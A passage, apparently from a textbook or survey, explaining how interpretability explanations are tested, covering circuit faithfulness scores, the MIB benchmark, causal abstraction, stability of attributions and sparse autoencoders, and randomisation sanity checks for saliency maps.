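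A circuit of 26 components has about 67 million subsets, so nobody checks them all. Recent work often removes only the circuit as a whole. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, uses

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{F(M \setminus C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

where $F(\varnothing)$ is what remains with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. The bank's incomplete circuit {D, A} gets exactly these scores, because without D the backup has no signal to pass on. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) uses a similar score called "kill", which compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating every candidate component. It has the same blind spot. Both scores can detect a backup that works independently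 of the circuit, but not one that shares a component with it.

### The circuit for indirect objects

On 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to identify a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, most of which fall into groups with a recognisable function. In the example, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

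Wang and colleagues checked several of these roles separately. For instance, they calculated what each name mover would write if it attended only to one name. That name ranked among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The team then ablated all the name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over their function, and the team added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so may encourage redundancy.

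The full circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. A simpler version, which omits the backup heads and some heads that push against the right answer, recovers about 97%, coming within 0.1 of the model's 3.56. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would be the better explanation, but removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that it was incomplete. The full circuit passed those tests but failed when the team searched step by step for the most damaging set to remove. That search produced incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Every component passed the minimality test, though the weakest changed the result by only about 1%.

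The 87% also excludes the blocks of neurons, which the team never ablated when testing the circuit. Removing every block after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes what the attention heads do while the blocks of neurons work normally.

Some of the best evidence for the circuit came from testing a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a sentence of the same length about John, the name already repeated, the error rate was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing about the circuit.

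### A score that moves with the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, identified six choices behind every such test:

- how finely to divide the model into components
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
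- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else

No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

They retested the indirect-object circuit using other ablation methods. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges at particular tokens, but had tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating edges at those tokens matches their description more closely, and it raised the median score to well over 100%. Ablating at every token lowered the scores, as did using resampled activations instead of averages. A score above 100% means that the circuit alone favours the right name over the wrong one by a larger margin than the whole model does. Something outside the circuit must therefore reduce that margin, and an explanation of the model's behaviour should include it.

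The faithfulness score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the separate scores of 75% and 200% gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which hides how badly the circuit fits some prompts. Miller and colleagues found scores on individual prompts in the tens of thousands of percent, which a model logit difference close to zero can easily produce.

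Even when we know how a model works, which edges belong in its circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a short program. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information and breaks the model, so the edge seems to belong in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the positions with identical ones, which changes nothing and makes the edge seem irrelevant. Researchers in an earlier study had included the edge and concluded that three search algorithms, all based on resampling, had failed to find the whole circuit. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling too, all three algorithms found it perfectly.

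They conclude that the ablation method partly determines the task. Zero ablation tests whether a circuit makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation tests whether it picks the right name when a name should come next. Both questions are legitimate and can have different answers, as with sufficiency and comprehensiveness. But this doesn't justify all the variation, because the indirect-object score also rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the mean, and that number is not part of the task.

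Later studies tend to report more than one measure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports faithfulness, sufficiency, necessity and size separately, and compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Every circuit outperformed all of its random sets. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses two kinds of ablation but still has the same difficulties as earlier studies. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's preference for the right answer, while an extended version of 189 heads did better than the intact model.

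### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

If scores depend on the ablation, researchers can compare methods only by using the same ablation for all of them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) does this by pairing every prompt with a fixed counterfactual prompt that supplies the replacement values. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The tasks are indirect-object identification, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer appears in the prompt, and school science questions. A private test set prevents researchers from tuning their methods to the test data.

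One track of the benchmark covers circuits, using the faithfulness ratio above, $f$. Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used this ratio for two purposes, to find components that help a model succeed and to find everything that affects its behaviour. They therefore define two scores. If $C_k$ is the circuit a method proposes when it may keep a share $k$ of the edges, then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

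The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit performs, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the model's, so 0 is best. The benchmark estimates both from circuits of ten sizes, between 0.1% and 100% of the edges.

Random circuits had a CMD of about 0.7. The best method overall, EAP-IG-inputs, scored between 0.00 and 0.04 on the indirect-object and arithmetic tasks but 0.22 on the harder science questions. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge. Surprisingly, exact patching, which patches the edges one by one, did not always work better. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, methods were scored on how well they ranked the edges, where 1 means that every true edge ranks above every false one. A random ranking scored 0.44, one gradient method 0.81, and exact patching only 0.28.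 This may be because Mueller and colleagues could only run exact patching on fewer examples. They also point out that the effects of ablating edges separately may not predict the effect of ablating them together, as with the bank's components A and B.

Large circuits dominate both integrals, so a good score on this track is little evidence that a method finds circuits small enough for anyone to read. Sizes from 0.1% to 1% of the edges make up less than 1% of the range of integration. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 1% or below, and everything from 2% upwards, would have an almost perfect CMD of 0.014.

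*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team averaged the edge scores of four methods, which raised the CPR for GPT-2's indirect-object task to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. However, circuits with an average faithfulness of 2.43 are at least 1.43 away from matching the model on average, so the higher CPR shows progress in finding components that help, not in explaining the model's behaviour. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign from sample to sample and chose among the rest more carefully. This improved several CMD scores by about 0.01 but worsened the score on Llama's multiple-choice questions to 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. The leaderboard stayed open after the competition.

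A circuit could also do well on the benchmark overall without explaining any of the model's errors, such as Llama 3.1's wrong answers to 122 of the 586 harder science questions in the public test set. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) separates the model's right and wrong answers to examine this.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

A circuit diagram shows which components matter but not what they compute. Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. They write the algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones. They also need a map $\tau$ that translates the network's activations into values of those variables, and a map $\omega$ that translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

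$$\tau(\text{network after change } I) = \text{algorithm after change } \omega(I)$$

for every permitted change $I$.

An interchange intervention tests one variable of the algorithm. The school method for adding 17 and 25 has a variable for the carried one, which is 1 because 7 + 5 is at least ten. For 30 + 47, it is 0. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but insert the 0 from 30 + 47, it gives 32 instead of 42. Now suppose someone claims that certain activations in a language model hold the carry. We run the model on 17 + 25, replace those activations with the ones from 30 + 47, and check whether it answers 32. The share of such tests in which network and algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy:

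$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,c)\in\mathcal{D}} \big[\,A_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b) = N_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of input pairs. In each pair, $b$ is the input we run and $c$ is the input that supplies the replacement. $A$ is the algorithm with variable $X$, and $N$ is the network with activations $\Pi$. The bracket is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

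*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A constructive abstraction specifies the location by assigning a separate block of the network's internal variables to each variable of the algorithm. Polysemantic neurons make such blocks hard to find, so researchers first re-express the activations in new coordinates with a reversible function called the alignment map. Distributed alignment search (DAS), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, trains this map to maximize interchange accuracy. DAS considers only rotations, so it can isolate a direction that runs across many neurons but can't transform the activations nonlinearly.

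The second track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses these tests and adds questions about the country, continent and language of cities. DAS did best overall. For the easier science questions, Mueller and colleagues proposed that a model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. At the best layer of Llama 3.1, DAS had an accuracy of 84% for the position and 99% for the letter. Replacing every activation at a suitable token and layer reached 100% for the letter but only 72% for the position. The position result is more informative because it requires separating the two variables, whereas it is easy to find a place where swapping every activation changes the answer.

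For the carry, DAS reached 65% at Llama's best layer, and no method did better than chance on Google's Gemma 2. These models may not use a carry at all, or they may represent it in a way that rotations can't isolate. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons for finding any of the variables. DAS had an advantage because it is the only one of these methods that learns its features from the proposed algorithm.

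Arad and colleagues report that one team in the 2025 competition improved on these results with low-dimensional and non-linear maps. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) presents a method that needs no explicit algorithm or curated list of input pairs. At its best layer, the method matched or beat the published DAS scores in all but two cases. However, it was only on par with DAS when both had the same data and training budget.

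### Maps that can match anything

Non-linear maps seem a natural next step, since a network may encode some variables non-linearly. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. They consider the interventions used in practice, whose replacement values come from other inputs, and make these assumptions:

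- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

This result is possible because an unrestricted map can carry out the algorithm in the network's place. Every input produces distinct activations, so the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable from it and write the value into the coordinates reserved for that variable. After the swap, the map can convert the new coordinates back into activations that lead the remaining layers to the predicted output. The assumptions guarantee that such activations exist, so the network passes the test.

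Sutter and colleagues found that training can produce such maps. They tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using an algorithm for the indirect-object task whose one internal variable records the order of the names. Their non-linear map, a small neural network, reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights. It also aligned the algorithm with trained models too small to do the task. Interchange accuracy from a map this flexible is therefore no evidence that a model uses the algorithm.

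But in another experiment, with a small network that compares pairs of inputs, one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were still too inflexible.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. For the largest model, the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task and came close to 100% only after full training. Another reason to prefer linear maps is that the next layer can read a linearly encoded variable with a single weighted sum, and a linear map does little computing of its own. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do so. This is weak evidence, because most researchers have looked only with linear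 maps.

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations revealed nothing meaningful in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on other examples. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting. Their trained maps worked on new test sentences, but accuracy was low when those sentences also used names that had not occurred in training. Ordinary held-out examples are therefore too easy a test. The new inputs should differ from the old ones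 in ways that make no difference to the proposed algorithm, as unfamiliar names do here. The benchmark's private test set for this task also uses new names, so a map that had only learned the old ones should do badly on it.

Claims do fail such tests. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a version of DAS on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems to find the carry in two versions of a language model. The rotation could use about half of the 4,096 coordinates, but on 64 new pairs it produced the predicted answer once for one version and eight times for the other. Accuracy was also below 10% on the pairs used to tune the method, so the search may have missed a carry that is there. Its failure doesn't prove that the models work without one.

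An algorithm may also describe a network correctly on some inputs but not on others, and an average score hides this. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) links two inputs if swapping the proposed variable between them works in both directions, then looks for groups of inputs that are all linked to one another. For example, an algorithm that scores 65% on average might be right for sums of small numbers and wrong for the rest. It would then be a true partial explanation with stated limits, provided that the groups also hold up on inputs that weren't used to form them.

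## Stability

An engineer at the bank who repeats an analysis on Tuesday expects to get Monday's answer, and two applicants with nearly identical files expect the same reasons for a refusal. Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same under changes that should not matter. Researchers use the word for at least four comparisons:

- explaining two nearly identical inputs that get the same output
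- explaining one output with two different methods
- running one method twice on the same model, with another random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) or another sample of data
- training the model again and explaining the new version

Whether an explanation is stable can depend on what is compared. For example, the gradient involves no random choices, so recalculating it for the same input always gives the same result, but it can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs.

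### Nearly identical inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how much an explanation can change in the neighbourhood of one input. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions for input $x$, their measure is

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability at an input $x$ as the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, over all $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. This ratio is called a local Lipschitz constant, and a lower value means a more stable explanation. If an input can't change by tiny amounts, as with a count of past crimes, they compare $x$ only with real cases in the test data. No value is right for every purpose, so they use the measure only to compare methods.

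In one comparison, LIME and SHAP, which query the model on altered inputs, were generally less stable than gradient-based methods. Part of this difference may come from randomness rather than sensitivity to small changes in the input, because LIME draws its altered inputs at random and can give two explanations for the same input. Gradient-based methods could also be unstable. For example, an almost invisible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff moved the network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a remarkably different saliency map.

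A low value is not enough to make an explanation good, because a method that returned the same heat map for every X-ray would score a perfect zero and still be useless.

A correct explanation can also have a high ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input. Two neurons that set negative values to zero can together compute $|x|$, the size of a number without its sign. The gradient of $|x|$ is −1 for negative inputs and +1 for positive ones, and both are correct because the function slopes in opposite directions on the two sides of zero. The outputs at −0.001 and 0.001 are identical and the inputs differ by 0.002, but the gradients differ by 2, so the ratio is 1,000. The ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach zero.

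Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not, and think it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model probably wants to see every influence, including erratic ones. Someone who wants to learn about the subject the model was trained on needs the influences that persist across similar inputs, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

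### Attacks on explanations

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for abrupt changes in heat maps. They altered a photograph in small steps, each chosen to change its heat map as much as possible, while limiting the change to any pixel and keeping the predicted label the same. Some attacks moved the centre of the heat map, and others shifted importance to a region chosen in advance. All three attribution methods they attacked could give very different maps for photographs that people can't tell apart. They worried about a doctor who uses such a map to decide where to take a biopsy.

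Their explanation is that a deep network's decision boundary is made up of many roughly flat pieces, so a small step can cross onto a piece with a different gradient, as happens at zero with $|x|$. The gradient maps before and after an attack may therefore both be faithful, which makes the result less damaging to the methods than it looks. The attack does show that a map for one photograph is a poor guide to the model's behaviour on photographs very close to it.

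In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a model's owner can also manipulate its explanations. The altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use often differ from real data, so the owner can train a detector to recognise them. The model can then discriminate by race when it scores real people and use an innocent rule whenever it detects an altered input. LIME and SHAP report the innocent rule, and this explanation could be perfectly stable even though it is false about how the model scores real people.

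Researchers have since found ways to make attributions harder to disturb. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a training procedure that made saliency maps for handwritten digits much more robust with little effect on accuracy. Because the procedure changes the model, it doesn't help with one already in use. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added, without changing the model. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME have a bounded Lipschitz constant, and that the bound falls as the noise increases.

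The extra stability can make SmoothGrad less accurate at individual points. For $|x|$ with noise of standard deviation 1, it gives 0.08 at $x = 0.1$, where the true slope is 1, because it correctly averages the slope over the neighbourhood. As the noise increases, the result approaches zero everywhere, which is the useless constant explanation again.

### Two methods, one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Almost none compared the attribution values directly, because the methods use different scales. Instead, they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. The researchers turned these answers into six measures of disagreement.

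Suppose one method gives the rejected applicant −18 for late payments, −12 for debt ratio and +5 for account age, and another gives −9, −20 and −2. With the top three features, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | What it calculates | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that both methods list | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both list in the same position | 1/3 |
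| Sign agreement | Share that both list with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings of chosen features | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features in the same order | 2/3 |

They applied these measures to six attribution methods. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the parts that the methods scored. LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on large regions, while two gradient methods had one of 0.001 on single pixels.

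Some of these figures need to be compared with chance. The COMPAS data have only seven features, and the study compared the top five, so any two lists share at least three features. Two random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71, so a value of 0.7 would be no better than chance. Their average rank agreement would be only 0.14, so rank agreement is more informative here.

Methods can also disagree without contradicting each other. Suppose the score falls by 9 for each late payment and by 20 for each unit of debt ratio. The gradient ranks debt ratio first. For an applicant with two late payments and a debt ratio of 0.6, multiplying each gradient by the input gives −18 and −12, which ranks late payments first. The two methods measure different things, as do the measures of faithfulness that rank explanations in opposite orders. In the COMPAS results, the plain gradient agreed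 strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, which also multiplies by the input. Agreement between the two groups was weaker.

To see how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 practitioners and researchers pairs selected for strong disagreement. About a third of the participants' reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better fitted their intuition. Nearly a quarter were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. People who choose by intuition favour a plausible explanation over a faithful one.

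Fourteen participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on a favourite method or a rule of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity. With so few respondents, these answers are weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods disagree less about it. That may be useful to a bank that has to issue consistent notices. However, agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right if the model was trained to produce it. A high faithfulness score is weaker evidence for the same reason if the explainer was trained on that score.

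### Sparse autoencoders with another seed

Many researchers hoped that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary would list the features a model really uses, even though the autoencoder starts from random weights. They could then check the list for, say, a feature that represents lying. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with the same data in the same order but different random seeds.

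Each autoencoder had about 33,000 features in no particular order, so the features had to be paired before they could be compared. An algorithm found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Every feature has one direction that detects it and another that writes it back into the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared if both directions led to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

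Two autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. For the larger model Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Failing to find a feature in one dictionary therefore doesn't show that the model lacks it. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not as a complete list of the model's features.

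Later work has made this conclusion less bleak. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words.

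Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of the activation space. For example, if another run finds the three feature directions from the earlier example of superposition turned by 60 degrees, each is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart (a cosine of 0.5), so no feature matches even though both sets span the same plane. In artificial data with known features, directions that shared a plane changed between runs in this way, while the others reappeared almost perfectly. The evidence from GPT-2 is less striking because the shared region is large. By their measure, the unstable features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones.

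Stability also depends on the autoencoder's design. An older type had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed 83% of the variation in the model's activity, compared with 89% for the type used in the main experiment. With more training, about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens. Researchers now use cross-seed matching to judge new training methods, as in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026).

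### Circuits from another sample

Searching for a circuit means estimating each edge's importance from a limited set of prompts, so another set may produce another circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the variation with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

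$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

One study made 100 new data sets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and used each to search for a circuit. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. When the prompts were paraphrased instead, the index was 0.80, or about 89% of edges shared.

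The instability begins with the measured effects of individual edges. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching an edge typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size, and the faster gradient estimates often varied by more than their average. A search keeps the edges whose average effect is above some cut-off, so a small change in an average can add or remove an edge. The index counts every edge equally, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the important edges may form a stable core.

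Changing the search settings can affect the resulting circuit more than changing the data. For a task about choosing a later year, two versions of one method found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in a version of Llama 3.2. The circuits shared only three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086, yet they were about equally good, giving a different answer from the model on 19% and 20% of prompts. The indirect-object results for the same model are harder to interpret because every circuit gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. Variation among these circuits is therefore weak evidence of how much good circuits vary.

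Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under resampling is above 0.8. They note that instability may come from too little data or rough estimates, and does not prove that the evidence fits several circuits equally well. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a guarantee that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the data set. Such a guarantee would rule out accidents of sampling, but a search could still return the same wrong circuit every time.

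### A retrained model

If the bank retrains its network and the explanations change, the old ones may still have been right, because they described a different network. For example, the old network could compute $3(a+b)$ and the new one $3a+3b$, which gives the same result through different steps. Stability under retraining is therefore evidence about a broader claim, such as that networks trained this way usually rely on late payments.

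The broader claim may hold even when the details vary. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve equations from physics. Autoencoders trained with different seeds found very different features in these networks, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 after matching. But a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable across networks trained from different seeds.

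### Whether robust explanations deserve trust

Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that trust in an opaque system needs explanations that are robust in two ways. First, different explanation methods should agree with one another, which they call explanatory robustness (ER). There is no known right answer to compare explanations with, so they borrow from science, where researchers often trust a result confirmed by several procedures that are prone to different errors. Second, each method must behave consistently by itself, since agreement can be a fluke. They call this explanation method robustness (EMR).

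Let $u$ and $v$ be two cases, each made up of an input and the model's output. $E(u)$ is one method's explanation of $u$, and $F(u)$ is another method's, translated into the same form. $D$ measures how far apart two cases are, and $d$ does the same for two explanations. The thresholds $r$ and $s$ depend on the context. A single method has to satisfy

$$\text{EMR-1:}\quad \text{if } D(u, v) < r_1, \text{ then } d(E(u), E(v)) < s_1$$

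$$\text{EMR-2:}\quad \text{if } D(u, v) > r_2, \text{ then } d(E(u), E(v)) > s_2$$

EMR-1 requires similar explanations for similar cases, and EMR-2 requires different explanations for different cases. Two methods with the same goal then have to satisfy

$$\text{ER-1:}\quad d(E(u), F(u)) < s_3$$

$$\text{ER-2:}\quad \text{if } D(u, v) > r_3, \text{ then } d(E(u), F(v)) > s_4$$

ER-1 requires two explanation methods to agree about the same case. ER-2 requires one method's explanation of a case to differ from the other's explanation of a very different case, so that the methods don't agree regardless of the case. Because different cases sometimes deserve the same explanation, Schuster and Boge allow weaker forms of EMR-2 and ER-2, which permit matching explanations of different cases with a small probability. They also state all four conditions for whole models instead of single cases, which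 covers retraining.

These conditions improve on the Lipschitz measure alone. The constant heat map and Rudin's nearly identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" pass EMR-1 but fail EMR-2.

Schuster and Boge go too far, though, when they say that explanations that fail the conditions cannot be considered reliable. The gradient of $|x|$ fails EMR-1, although it is correct everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. The gradient of the log-odds in the bank's old logistic regression is the same list of weights for every applicant, so it fails even the weaker form of EMR-2, yet it describes the model exactly. Schuster and Boge would let the thresholds vary for known exceptions, but we can know that this is an exception only if we already know that the model is linear. A failure is a reason to investigate, and sometimes we will find that the explanation was right.

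Passing a stability test does not prove that an explanation is correct, as Schuster and Boge accept. The argument from agreement between methods depends on the methods making different errors. If three methods are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, all three are wrong in only 0.1% of cases. But if their errors come from a shared assumption that fails in 10% of cases, all three are wrong in that same 10%.

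Schuster and Boge say that SHAP, LIME and saliency maps seem, at first sight, to have different sources of error. However, Krishna and colleagues report a later analysis by Han and colleagues, which found that leading attribution methods all approximate the model with a linear one near the input. The methods differ in how they measure the fit and how large a neighbourhood they use. They may therefore all fail where a linear approximation is poor.

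Suppose the bank's network calculates a separate penalty for each of twenty problems and deducts only the largest. An applicant has a penalty of 30 for late payments and 20 for her debt ratio. The gradient for her debt ratio is zero, and removing that problem alone changes nothing, so both methods identify late payments as the only factor. They would identify the same factor for similar applicants, except near ties, and usually a different one for applicants with different problems. The methods agree and respond sensibly to changes, so they broadly meet the conditions. But if the applicant clears her late payments, she regains only 10 points, because the penalty for her debt ratio now applies. Removing both problems together would reveal that her debt ratio matters too, but adding another method that changes one factor at a time would only strengthen the mistaken agreement.

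## Tests against chance and against rival explanations

An explanation method can fit a network well and give stable results even when there is nothing to explain. The edge detector in Tomsett and colleagues' comparison scored among the best on one measure of faithfulness, although its output doesn't depend on the network. To guard against this, researchers run the same method on a null model, a deliberately meaningless comparison such as a network with random weights. If the method does equally well there, its success on the trained network is not evidence that it found anything the network learned.

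### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this comparison for heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compares the heat map at each stage with the original.

The label test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares a network trained on the correct labels with a second network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. The second network memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, but its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. A method that explains what a network learned about the relation between images and labels should give very different maps for the two networks. If a network is retrained on CT scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses and the explanations stay the same, those explanations can't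 show how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients to highlight regions in a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Guided backpropagation calculates a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the layers, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the resulting map by the GradCAM map. Both methods' maps for a photograph classifier hardly changed, even with every layer randomised.

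The maps that failed also looked much like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues showed how this can happen in a network with a single layer of small image filters. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby filter outputs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a plain area and changes at an edge, so the map traces outlines whatever the network has learned. People expect outlines to matter, so they easily mistake such a map for an explanation.

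Integrated gradients and gradient times input passed the test only when the comparison included the signs of the scores. In images of handwritten digits, the background pixels are zero, so multiplying by the input gives zero there whatever the weights are, and the digit remains visible in the map of a random network. The signs of the scores did change, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

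### Objections to the randomisation tests

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that the weight test conflicts with tests that cover parts of the image. Guided backpropagation did badly on the weight test, but it did clearly better than the gradient on a test that replaced image regions with blurred copies.

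They show that pure noise can pass the weight test. One common measure of similarity between two heat maps contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the same patch in the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance close to zero, so the measure rates them as very different, which counts as a good result. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, and this may be part of the reason the gradient does well.

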